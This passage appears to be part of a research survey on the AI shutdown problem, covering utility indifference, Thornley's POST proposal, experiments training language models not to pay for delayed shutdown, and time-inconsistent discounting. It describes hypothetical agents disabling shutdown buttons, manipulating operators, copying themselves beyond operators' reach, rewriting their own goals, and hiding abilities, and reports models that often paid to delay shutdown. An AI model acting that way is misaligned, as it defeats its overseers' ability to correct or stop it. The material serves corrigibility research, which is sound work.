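The second condition means that the agent won't give anything up to change the probability of shutdown. Audere illustrates the conflict with a war between Northland and Southland, in which the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent sends a courier to carry a bet on the outcome to one of the countries. The courier is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

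| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The two conditions lead the agent in a circle:

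1. It starts with a courier to Northland and a bet on Northland. Betting on Southland instead doesn't affect the war and has a higher expected utility, so sane pure bets makes it prefer that.
2. Sending the Southland bet to Southland pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference makes it prefer that.
3. With the courier in Southland, a bet on Northland has the higher expected utility, so sane pure bets makes it prefer that.
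4. Sending the Northland bet to Northland pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference returns it to its starting point.

Audere shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally. Dropping completeness wouldn't prevent the cycle, because the two conditions already supply all four of its preferences.

Soares and colleagues' agent avoids the cycle by betting badly. It acts as if nobody will press the button, so it ignores anything it would lose if somebody did. In Audere's example, an agent that wants paperclips would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, no matter how likely somebody is to press it.

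We may not want an agent to satisfy sane pure bets. One reader of the proof imagined an AI tasked with increasing human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer and also makes them love the AI. Both plans could leave almost no chance of shutdown, and the virus would work faster, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. Audere recommends looking for agents that violate one of the two conditions in limited and safe ways, and doesn't claim that the shutdown problem is unsolvable.

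The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that a stronger demand than indifference does conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In his model, an AI ends up in state A, B or C. People may correct the AI by taking control and steering it to one of these states, but it can disable their control and then choose any of the three.

If the AI cares only about which state it reaches, it can't strictly prefer being corrected towards A over disabling the correction mechanism, because after disabling it the AI could still go to A by itself. It will accept correction towards each of the three states only if it is indifferent among them, which leaves it without a useful goal.

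Suppose instead that the AI also cares whether people corrected it. If it ranked every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one, it would never disable their control over it. But if people weren't planning to correct it, the same ranking would give it a reason to manipulate them into doing so. An AI that always prefers to accept correction but never seeks it needs a ranking that changes with the situation, which no fixed utility function over final outcomes can provide.

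Turner notes that his model makes many simplifying assumptions, and he has since rejected its treatment of reward functions as goals. He also points out that a reward can depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. This lets its ranking change with the situation, though he doesn't consider this a full solution.

Utility indifference avoids the conflict because it only requires the AI to rank each corrected outcome equal to the best uncorrected one, which a coherent agent can do. But a tie gives the AI no positive reason to accept correction, so even a small advantage from disabling people's control would make it prefer to disable it.

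### Faults in a perfectly coherent agent

An indifferent agent won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown button working. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that making the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that U_S is −1,000 if the machines fail to stop.

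| | Normal operation | Shutdown utility | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent lets the machines ignore the button because the compensation grows to cover the disaster. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. Even a slight benefit would then be enough reason to dismantle the button.

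The agent has no reason to preserve the compensation either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it would expect neither a gain nor a loss from deleting the compensation from its own reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the second goal, so that the agent keeps a small stake in it. Armstrong warned in 2010 that maintaining indifference in a self-improving AI would take great care.

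The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press, a] is 10, and the compensation raises the agent's expected utility to 10, as if every toss had landed heads.

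An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could reason about what its actions cause rather than what they are correlated with. They leave the details to future work.

Researchers' attempted repairs depart from ordinary expected utility. One rule makes the agent treat the probability that the button is pressed as fixed at, for example, 25%, so it has no incentive to change that probability. Arbital describes how this fails when an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

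Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent should evaluate a button press as if something outside the world had caused it, which makes linking the button to the asteroid pointless. The article suggests that this agent might misbehave too, because it can no longer account for real correlations between the button and other events.

A reader of Audere's proof proposed a simpler version with fixed weights. The reader observed that no utility function seems to represent it, so the agent must be irrational in some way. The reader leaned towards thinking this is what we want, but hadn't shown that such an agent would keep following the rule once it could rewrite itself.

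## Do incomplete preferences make an AI easier or harder to shut down?

An AI that has no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late has no reason to give anything up for either, even if one becomes more attractive. Incomplete preferences can therefore make an AI easier to shut down, but only if the missing preferences are the ones between earlier and later shutdown. Language models trained to lack these preferences have become less willing to give something up to delay shutdown, though they still do so in most tests. Critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences will accept bad trades or gradually complete its preferences. A simple rule prevents the bad trades, but there is only a partial answer to the second objection.

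### Why a useful agent cares when it shuts down

Thornley proved two theorems that together explain the problem. Under the first, an agent that would rather have its shutdown button unpressed prevents the pressing, and one that would rather have it pressed presses it, although either could leave the button alone. The assumptions that Thorstad lists each have a job in the proof:

- The agent plans by backward induction, working out what it would do after each action, so it knows which lottery each action leads to.
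- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. With a weak form of independence, this means that the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result, so if it wants the button unpressed, it ranks preventing a press above leaving the button alone.
- Transitivity joins these comparisons into one ranking, and option-set independence ensures that the ranking of any two actions still holds when all three are available.

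None of this makes the agent prefer one result to the other. Completeness does that, as Thornley shows in *The Shutdown Problem*. He calls each possible life of the agent, up to the moment it shuts down, a trajectory. Suppose the agent's job is to make money. To be of any use, it must prefer a long trajectory in which it earns $2 to an equally long one in which it earns $1. Now compare both with a short trajectory, in which someone presses the button early:

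1. If the agent has no preference between the short trajectory and the $1 long one, completeness makes it exactly indifferent. Any improvement breaks the tie, so it prefers the $2 long trajectory to the short one.
2. If it has no preference between the short trajectory and the $2 long one, then by the same reasoning it prefers the short trajectory to the $1 long one.

Adding long trajectories worth $3, $4 and so on doesn't help, because the agent can be indifferent between the short trajectory and at most one of them. In every other comparison, it has a preference about when it shuts down. An agent with a preferential gap avoids this problem because it can lack a preference between the short trajectory and each of the long ones.

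Thorstad doubts that the first theorem tells us much about catastrophes, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would go badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent to defying that request. Thornley intends his proposal for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent, so Thorstad's reply doesn't make the proposal redundant.

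### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A POST agent that wanted only paperclips would prefer a long trajectory with ten paperclips to an equally long one with nine, but would have no preference between either of them and a short trajectory with one.

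A lottery win would give an exactly indifferent agent a reason to resist shutdown, but a POST agent would still have no preference about when it shuts down. The gaps in its preferences are also wider than most people's. Someone who can't choose between an apple and an orange would presumably take the apple if it came with $1,000, but no improvement is large enough to give a POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

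Thornley argues that POST is easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown. Developers can directly observe how long an agent ran, but they need judgement to decide what counts as resistance. For example, they must distinguish an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, which is resistance, from one that avoids it by satisfying its user.

Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A POST agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those in which it runs for the same time before shutdown. Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because in practice neither action makes the length certain. Resistance may fail, and people may change their minds about pressing the button, so each action leaves some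 chance of every length. The agent is then choosing between lotteries over the same lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

Thornley assumes that a competent agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if a wheel picks a customer's ice cream and she has no preference between the flavors, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley combines this assumption with POST and some further conditions to derive Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths.

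In one of his examples, an AI that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent would allow it, because resisting would leave the agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

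### Ignoring the probability of shutdown

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for an early shutdown and the other for a late one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Thornley derives a stronger condition for such cases, Neutrality+, under which the agent picks the option X with the highest value of

Σ uₗ(X)

Here uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the agent's trajectory has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

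Each function uₗ exists because the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when it compares trajectories of a single length. Designers set the functions' scales by training the agent to be indifferent between a gain at one length and a gain at another. The scales can give some lengths more weight, as if those lengths were more likely. Whatever the weights, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

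A neutral+ agent's preferences between lotteries over the same lengths are complete. If Thornley is right that an agent will face only choices between such lotteries after release, its preferential gaps will never appear directly in its choices. The gaps make the agent ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

The drawback is that such an agent can be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Honesty earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent that cares only about money steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to value honesty. Developers would have to get POST right at the first attempt, but could correct the agent's other preferences later.

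A neutral+ agent might also resist if staying on would be evidence of its power. Suppose the paperclip AI expects that if it resists and stays on, it must be capable enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so it resists. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because staying on after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

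POST doesn't guarantee that any new AI the agent builds will allow shutdown either. Thornley points out that exact copies would share the agent's preferences, and that building a different kind of AI would probably require a training process that people could notice.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train POST agents. The agent plays the same small game many times, and a trajectory length pays less the more often the agent has already chosen it. The reward for collecting a coin is

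λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose
- i is the number of the current game, and N is how many earlier games had this length
- k is the number of available lengths
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one in eight of the first ten games. In the eleventh, the multiplier is 0.9³, or 0.73, for the longer length and 0.9⁻³, or 1.37, for the shorter one. The agent can't deliberately alternate between the lengths, because it can't remember its earlier choices or tell the games apart. The researchers prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

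The games took place on small grids with coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, a game lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best reachable coin was worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with the new reward and ten default agents with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 games each. They also trained agents on eight other grids.

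They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

which for two lengths ranges from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses them equally often. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose and with a small discount for delay.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
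|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Discounted for repeating a length | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Agents trained with the new reward chose between the two lengths almost perfectly at random. They were slightly less useful than the default agents but learned to collect coins about as quickly. In a separate experiment, one length's coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other's, and neutrality stayed above 0.5, a level that corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11.

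Thorstad objects that such agents perform much worse. In the main grid, a default agent nearly always gets the coin worth 3, while an agent with maximum scores on both measures gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half. If the coin in the longer game were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still miss it half the time. Thornley and colleagues chose their measure over total coins because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer trajectories. They don't expect agents to choose lengths at random after release, when no action settles the length for certain. The loss in performance would then come from recklessness, as with the agent that gives up a near-certain $100 to steal an extra dollar.

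### Tests on language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The researchers reran the language-model experiments in October 2026 because the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier results. The updated paper also reports that neural networks trained with the discounted reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality on new grids, while default networks scored 0. The discounted-reward networks also scored 11% to 17% higher than the default ones for usefulness. The researchers suspect that acting randomly kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

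The new experiments used four fairly small language models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each training prompt described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it would shut down. In most prompts, the model also chose whether to hand in stronger or weaker work. In one prompt, the work would score 5 or 3 with an early shutdown and 9 or 7 with a late one. On new kinds of task, neutrality was at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with the discounted reward. The models still almost always handed in the stronger work.

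These results come close to the test for a preferential gap that earlier studies of language models lacked. The models reliably chose the higher score between options of the same length, but often chose at random between different lengths even when one offered a higher score. A model that was indifferent between lengths would have chosen the higher score in both cases.

According to the theory, a model that chooses lengths at random should also refuse to make a later shutdown more likely if doing so would worsen its work. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts that offered the model such a trade. In one, the model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, and its work would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, for an average of 5.1. The model could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25% by spending time on a script to manage its running time. A neutral model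 would decline, because the script would lower its scores to 1 and 7, even though it would raise the average to 5.5.

The table gives the share of answers in which the AI paid for a later shutdown. The last two columns come from a follow-up test, in which paying raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary training | Discounted reward | Ordinary training, small gain | Discounted reward, small gain |
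|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The discounted reward made all four models pay less often, as predicted, but in the main test they still paid about two-thirds of the time or more. Part of the drop could be due to more random answers, which would make a model that nearly always pays do so less often. But randomness alone can't push a rate from above 50% to below it, and when the gain was small, Qwen fell clearly below 50% and Granite fell just below. All four models also still acted to delay shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved their work, which suggests that their answers hadn't simply become more random.

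All these shutdowns were hypothetical. Cullen and colleagues plan to test the method on agents that use computers and browse websites, where resisting shutdown would require actions as well as a stated choice.

### The trades that leave an agent worse off

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences do worse than they could, and so have a reason to complete them. The simplest version of the problem is a series of trades. Suppose a POST agent expects a long trajectory in which it will earn $2:

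1. Someone offers to swap this for a short trajectory in which it earns $1. It has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap the short trajectory for a long one in which it earns $1. Again it has no preference and may accept.
3. It now has a long trajectory worth $1, although it started with one worth $2.

The coffee drinker in the money pump preferred each new cup to the last, but this agent only lacks a reason to refuse, so it might avoid the loss by luck. If it decided on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it would lose a dollar a quarter of the time.

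The agent could protect itself by refusing every swap that it doesn't positively prefer. Wentworth and Lorell compare such an agent to a committee that trades only when every member approves. They argue that the members could do better by agreeing in advance to accept certain swaps. To see how, suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations:

| | If it refuses the swap | If it accepts the swap |
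|---|---|---|
| First situation | Short trajectory, $1 | Long trajectory, $2 |
| Second situation | Long trajectory, $1 | Short trajectory, $2 |

If the agent refuses both swaps, it has an even chance of a short or a long trajectory and earns $1 either way. If it accepts both, the chances are the same but it earns $2, so it prefers to commit in advance to accepting both. In the first situation, it will then behave as if it preferred the $2 long trajectory to the $1 short one. Enough such commitments could make it behave like an agent with complete preferences.

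Neutrality doesn't prevent this. If the first situation had a 90% probability, the commitment would raise the chance of a long trajectory from 10% to 90%. A neutral agent would still make the commitment, because it would earn more at each length. Thornley's guarantee covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up, and he argues that nearly all resistance does. Designers would need to make sure a delayed shutdown never came with a bonus.

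### Petersen's reply and the worry about trammelling

Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the agent may follow any plan that its preferences allow, unless that plan was worse than another it could have chosen earlier. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from its last decision will never take a series of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off. The proof also covers decisions under uncertainty.

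In the series of trades, the agent may still swap its $2 long trajectory for the short one. It must then refuse the $1 long trajectory, because it has already given up the better $2 one. Gustafsson argues that letting past options affect a choice in this way is irrational. Thornley answers that the agent only needs to be able to make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers would call that rational.

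Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has given up the $2 long trajectory acts as if it preferred the short trajectory to the $1 long one. The worry is that such restrictions might accumulate over a long series of choices until the agent behaved as if it had no gaps left, which is known as trammelling. A trammelled POST agent could start out with no preference about when it shuts down and end up with one.

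Petersen proves limits on how far an agent's choices can fill the gaps in its preferences. If no new options appear as the agent goes along, none of the gaps fill. In the series of trades, for example, the agent would never have chosen the $1 long trajectory while the $2 one was available, so refusing it later doesn't fill a gap. If new options do appear, some gaps may fill, but the number of options the agent can't compare puts a permanent upper limit on how many, so some sets of options will remain that it can't rank, however many choices it makes.

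These limits apply most naturally to agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. For agents that do know, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument that choosing a better overall plan doesn't change the agent's preferences. An agent that commits to both swaps is acting on an existing preference between plans. This defends the agent's rationality well, but it wouldn't reassure someone who wanted to shut the agent down in the first situation and saw it choose the longer trajectory every time.

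The theorems also don't show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule. Thornley and colleagues want to test whether today's language-model agents satisfy some of the related conditions, such as refusing to give anything up to shift probability from one outcome to another when they prefer neither.

### Which shutdown methods gaps help and which they defeat

Thornley's proposal requires preferential gaps between all trajectories of different lengths. Accidental gaps are much less useful. An AI might be unable to compare shutting down with finishing a routine task, but still strongly prefer finishing an important task to shutting down, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

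Incomplete preferences rule out exact utility indifference, though rough compensation can still leave the agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. To keep such an agent from disabling the button at random, designers would also need it to refuse to give up anything to switch between outcomes it can't compare.

Another proposal is to make shutdown the AI's goal and have it do useful work to earn shutdown. This would fail completely if the AI had a preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on, because it would have no reason to do the work.

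Training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button is compatible with POST, since the dislike can apply between trajectories of the same length. The two methods also support each other, because a neutral agent won't do something it dislikes, even weakly, just to change when it shuts down.

A shutdown commitment depends on the AI preferring to keep it when the order arrives. If the AI has a preferential gap between obeying and carrying on, it might do either. It could stick to its earlier plan, which is also how a POST agent avoids the bad trades.

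## Can an agent with time-inconsistent preferences keep a commitment to shut down?

A time-inconsistent agent can sincerely plan to shut down and then refuse when the order arrives. It keeps the commitment only if it sticks to plans it no longer prefers, or if it binds itself before its preferences change. Foresight can make things worse, because an agent that wants to resist shutdown but expects to give in later has a reason to prevent itself from giving in. Language models seem to discount future money too little for a delay of a few days to reverse a clear preference, but the measurements don't show whether they change their minds as a date approaches.

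### Which discount functions are consistent

A discount function sets the weight, w(t), that an agent gives to a reward t days away. The gym-goer discounted hyperbolically, with w(t) = 1/(1 + kt), while exponential discounting uses w(t) = γᵗ. A third kind, constant-horizon discounting, uses

w(t) = 1 if t < H, and 0 otherwise

An agent with H = 2 cares equally about today and tomorrow, and not at all about later days.

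In all three functions, the weight depends only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that the only time-consistent function of this kind is the exponential one. Their own theorem also covers agents whose discounting changes with age. If d(k, t) is the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t, the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every day k, there is a constant αₖ such that

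d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

The agent can scale the weights on all remaining dates by the same factor without ever changing its best plan. But if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, there is always a pair of rewards, one on each date, whose ranking reverses.

Today, the agent weights tomorrow by w(1) and the day after by w(2). Tomorrow, it will weight the same two days by w(0) and w(1). Consistency requires w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0), and likewise for later days, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before, which is Strotz's result.

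An agent that weights rewards by calendar date can be time-consistent without discounting exponentially. For example, it could value all rewards equally until the end of the year and ignore everything after that. A constant-horizon agent is time-inconsistent because its horizon moves forward every day.

### A change of mind two days before the order

Suppose an AI knows that its operators will order it to shut down on day 10. If it complies, they will use its computer to finish a project worth 10 to the AI on day 12. If it resists, it will finish a smaller task worth 6 on day 10. The table compares an AI with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay in days) and one with exponential weights of 0.9^(delay in days).

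| Day | Complying (hyperbolic) | Resisting (hyperbolic) | Complying (exponential) | Resisting (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 2.82 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.56 | 4.86 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 7.29 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 6.00 | 8.10 | 6.00 |

On day 0, the hyperbolic AI plans to comply. It is indifferent when the order is two days away, and it prefers to resist once the order is closer than that, although it has learned nothing new about the project or the task. The exponential AI complies throughout, because two extra days of waiting always multiply a reward's value by 0.81.

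Both AIs would pass a test of their intentions on day 0. A test of a shutdown commitment therefore has to include the moment when the AI would benefit from resisting.

Exponential discounting doesn't guarantee compliance. An AI that discounts by a factor of 0.7 per day would value complying at 4.9 on day 10 and would plan from the start to resist. Its consistency would still help, because people could discover this plan on day 0.

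Because of such reversals, no fixed compensation keeps a time-inconsistent agent indifferent to shutdown. If the only reward for complying is compensation on day 12, the hyperbolic AI needs 7.09 to be indifferent on day 0 but 18 on day 10, while the exponential AI needs 7.41 on every day. Designers could avoid the problem by delivering the compensation on day 10, when the payoff from resisting would arrive. Any discount function based on delay would then give the two payoffs equal weight every day.

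### Shutting down tomorrow, every day

Lattimore and Hutter show that a constant-horizon agent can put off collecting a reward forever. At each step, their agent can collect a reward or wait, and it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. With a horizon of two steps, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never earns anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step.

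The same structure could postpone shutdown forever, but this is an inference because the paper doesn't discuss shutdown. Suppose an AI must hand over its work before it shuts down, and each extra day makes the handover slightly better. An AI with a two-day horizon would plan every day to shut down the next day, and would truthfully say so if asked. A firm deadline would solve the problem if the AI gained nothing by waiting past it.

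Lattimore and Hutter add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, even though many of them search a fixed number of moves ahead. They presume it is rare because few games reward waiting in this way.

Small departures from consistency do little harm by the agent's own standards. Lattimore and Hutter measure regret by applying the agent's first-day weights to the best plan and to what the agent actually does, and taking the difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

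regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

Here D(j, k) is the total difference between the weights the agent uses on days j and k, summed over every date from the later of the two days onwards. Day t is the first day on which the best plan's remaining expected value is at most ε. If the weights are exponential except for rounding errors, every D is tiny, so the regret is small. With weights of 1/(1 + delay), however, D(j, j + 1) is 1, as large as the biggest possible reward, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

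An agent with small regret could still fail to shut down, because regret measures only what the agent loses, not what people lose. If the reward for complying were 7.42 in the earlier example, the exponential AI would value complying at 6.01 on day 10 and resisting at 6. A rounding error could then make it resist, and its regret would be only 0.01.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An AI with time-inconsistent preferences could be naive, sophisticated or resolute. A sophisticated one plans as if it were playing a game with its later selves.

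In the shutdown example, a naive hyperbolic AI resists when the order comes. Before day 8 it does not prepare to resist, because it still expects and wants to comply.

A sophisticated AI knows on day 0 that it will later want to resist shutdown. It then values complying 0.22 more than resisting, so it would sacrifice up to 0.22 to bind itself, perhaps by giving its operators sole control of its power supply. By day 10, it would sacrifice up to 2.67 to undo the binding. The binding therefore has to hold against an AI that has much more to gain from breaking it than it had from creating it.

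If the AI can't bind itself, it may settle for a less attractive but more certain option. Suppose that on day 0 it can shut down immediately for a reward of 0.6. A naive AI declines because it expects to comply later, which it values at 0.77. A sophisticated AI accepts because it knows it would otherwise resist later, which it values at only 0.55.

Swapping the payoffs reverses the effect of foresight. Suppose complying is worth 6 on day 10 and resisting is worth 10 on day 12, because the AI gets to finish a project itself. On day 0, an AI that discounts hyperbolically prefers to resist, but on day 10 it will prefer to comply.

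| Agent | Resisting pays sooner | Complying pays sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to comply, then resists | Plans to resist, then complies |
| Sophisticated | Binds itself to comply if it can, and otherwise resists | Binds itself to resist if it can, and otherwise complies |
| Resolute | Complies | Resists |

When complying brings the earlier reward, the naive AI is the safest of the three, because it never carries out its plan to resist. The sophisticated AI has a motive to stop its later selves from complying, for example by copying itself to a computer that its operators can't reach. It might do this well before the shutdown order, while its operators expect any resistance to come on day 10. The resolute AI resists because it planned to, so resoluteness is useful only if the original plan was to shut down.

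Foresight also keeps the agent from always waiting one more step. If its third-step self would wait, its second-step self has to collect immediately, since it cares about nothing after the third step. The first-step self can therefore wait and rely on its successor to collect 2/3. But in a second equilibrium, the agent collects 1/2 at the first step. Lattimore and Hutter consider the lack of a unique answer another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

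One way to build a resolute agent is to have it keep its first-day weights permanently. Such an agent is time-consistent whatever those weights are, by their theorem. On day 10 of the original example, it would still give days 10 and 12 the weights 1/11 and 1/13, so it would comply. Another way is to train the agent to follow its commitment even when it would prefer not to. This requires more than Thornley asks of a POST agent, which has to stick to its plan only where it has no preference against doing so.

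### Why a rational AI might be inconsistent

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that being rational does not guarantee that an AI will be time-consistent. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it chooses what it most prefers. None of these conditions restricts how the agent discounts the future. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the exponential discount function in 1937, stressed that the assumptions behind it were arbitrary.

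Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an advanced AI's utility function emerged unpredictably from the AI's code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. An AI that took its preferences from people could inherit their inconsistency. Only programmers who could choose the utility function could avoid the problem, and the paper urges them to choose a consistent one.

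The first of these arguments is the weakest. Counting the possible functions gives little evidence about which ones training will produce, and an AI that didn't discount at all would also be time-consistent. The argument does show that satisfying the standard axioms isn't enough to make a shutdown commitment reliable.

An AI that disagreed with its future self would have a reason to control it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could rewrite its own utility function, replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay until a reward and m is the time since the rewrite. If the AI did this on day 0, then on day 10 it would give a reward due on day 12 a weight of 1/13, the same as on day 0. The AI would be resolute because the weight it gave each dated reward would no longer change over time.

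The paper also gives reasons why the agent might not change its utility function. Its creators might have blocked it from doing so, or it might be hiding this ability until it is too strong for people to stop. It could also bind its future self in other ways, such as by reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting its information so that it defers to the earlier plan.

Developers face a dilemma over whether to let an AI with time-inconsistent preferences edit its own goals. If it can, it might lock in its current preferences in a way that also stops developers from correcting them. Blocking such edits is a sensible precaution, but the AI might then look for other ways to constrain its future choices.

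### When a change of mind is reasonable

People also change their plans because they learn something. An AI that agreed on day 0 to shut down might discover on day 10 that the order came from an intruder. Refusing would break its commitment but wouldn't show that its preferences were time-inconsistent.

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how hard it is to tell time-inconsistent preferences from consistent ones. In one experiment it discusses, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose it when they could revise their decision on the day. Consistent preferences can explain this change, even though it looks like a clear case of temptation.

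Suppose each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units of utility. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know in advance how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and 62% do, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, so only 20% choose it, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

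Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. When options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, choices rule out time-consistent preferences only if someone ranks one option above another in advance and later always reverses that ranking. They know of no study of revised choices that found such a consistent reversal. In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods but on average do only 45% of it then. Depending on what people learned and when, the same data imply anything from an extreme bias towards the present to an extreme bias towards the future.

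Giving something up to restrict one's own future choices is more informative, and *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) notes that economists look for such choices as "smoking guns". The published version of Strack and Taubinsky (2026) adds that researchers can identify inconsistency if they can price the options against something whose value stays the same, such as money in the distant future.

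With an AI, researchers can control the information. They can give a language model the same facts twice, changing only the date in the prompt, and check whether it always reverses its choice. This would detect a reversal on a shutdown order better than comparing the model's commitment with its behavior weeks later, after thousands of new messages.

### How language models discount

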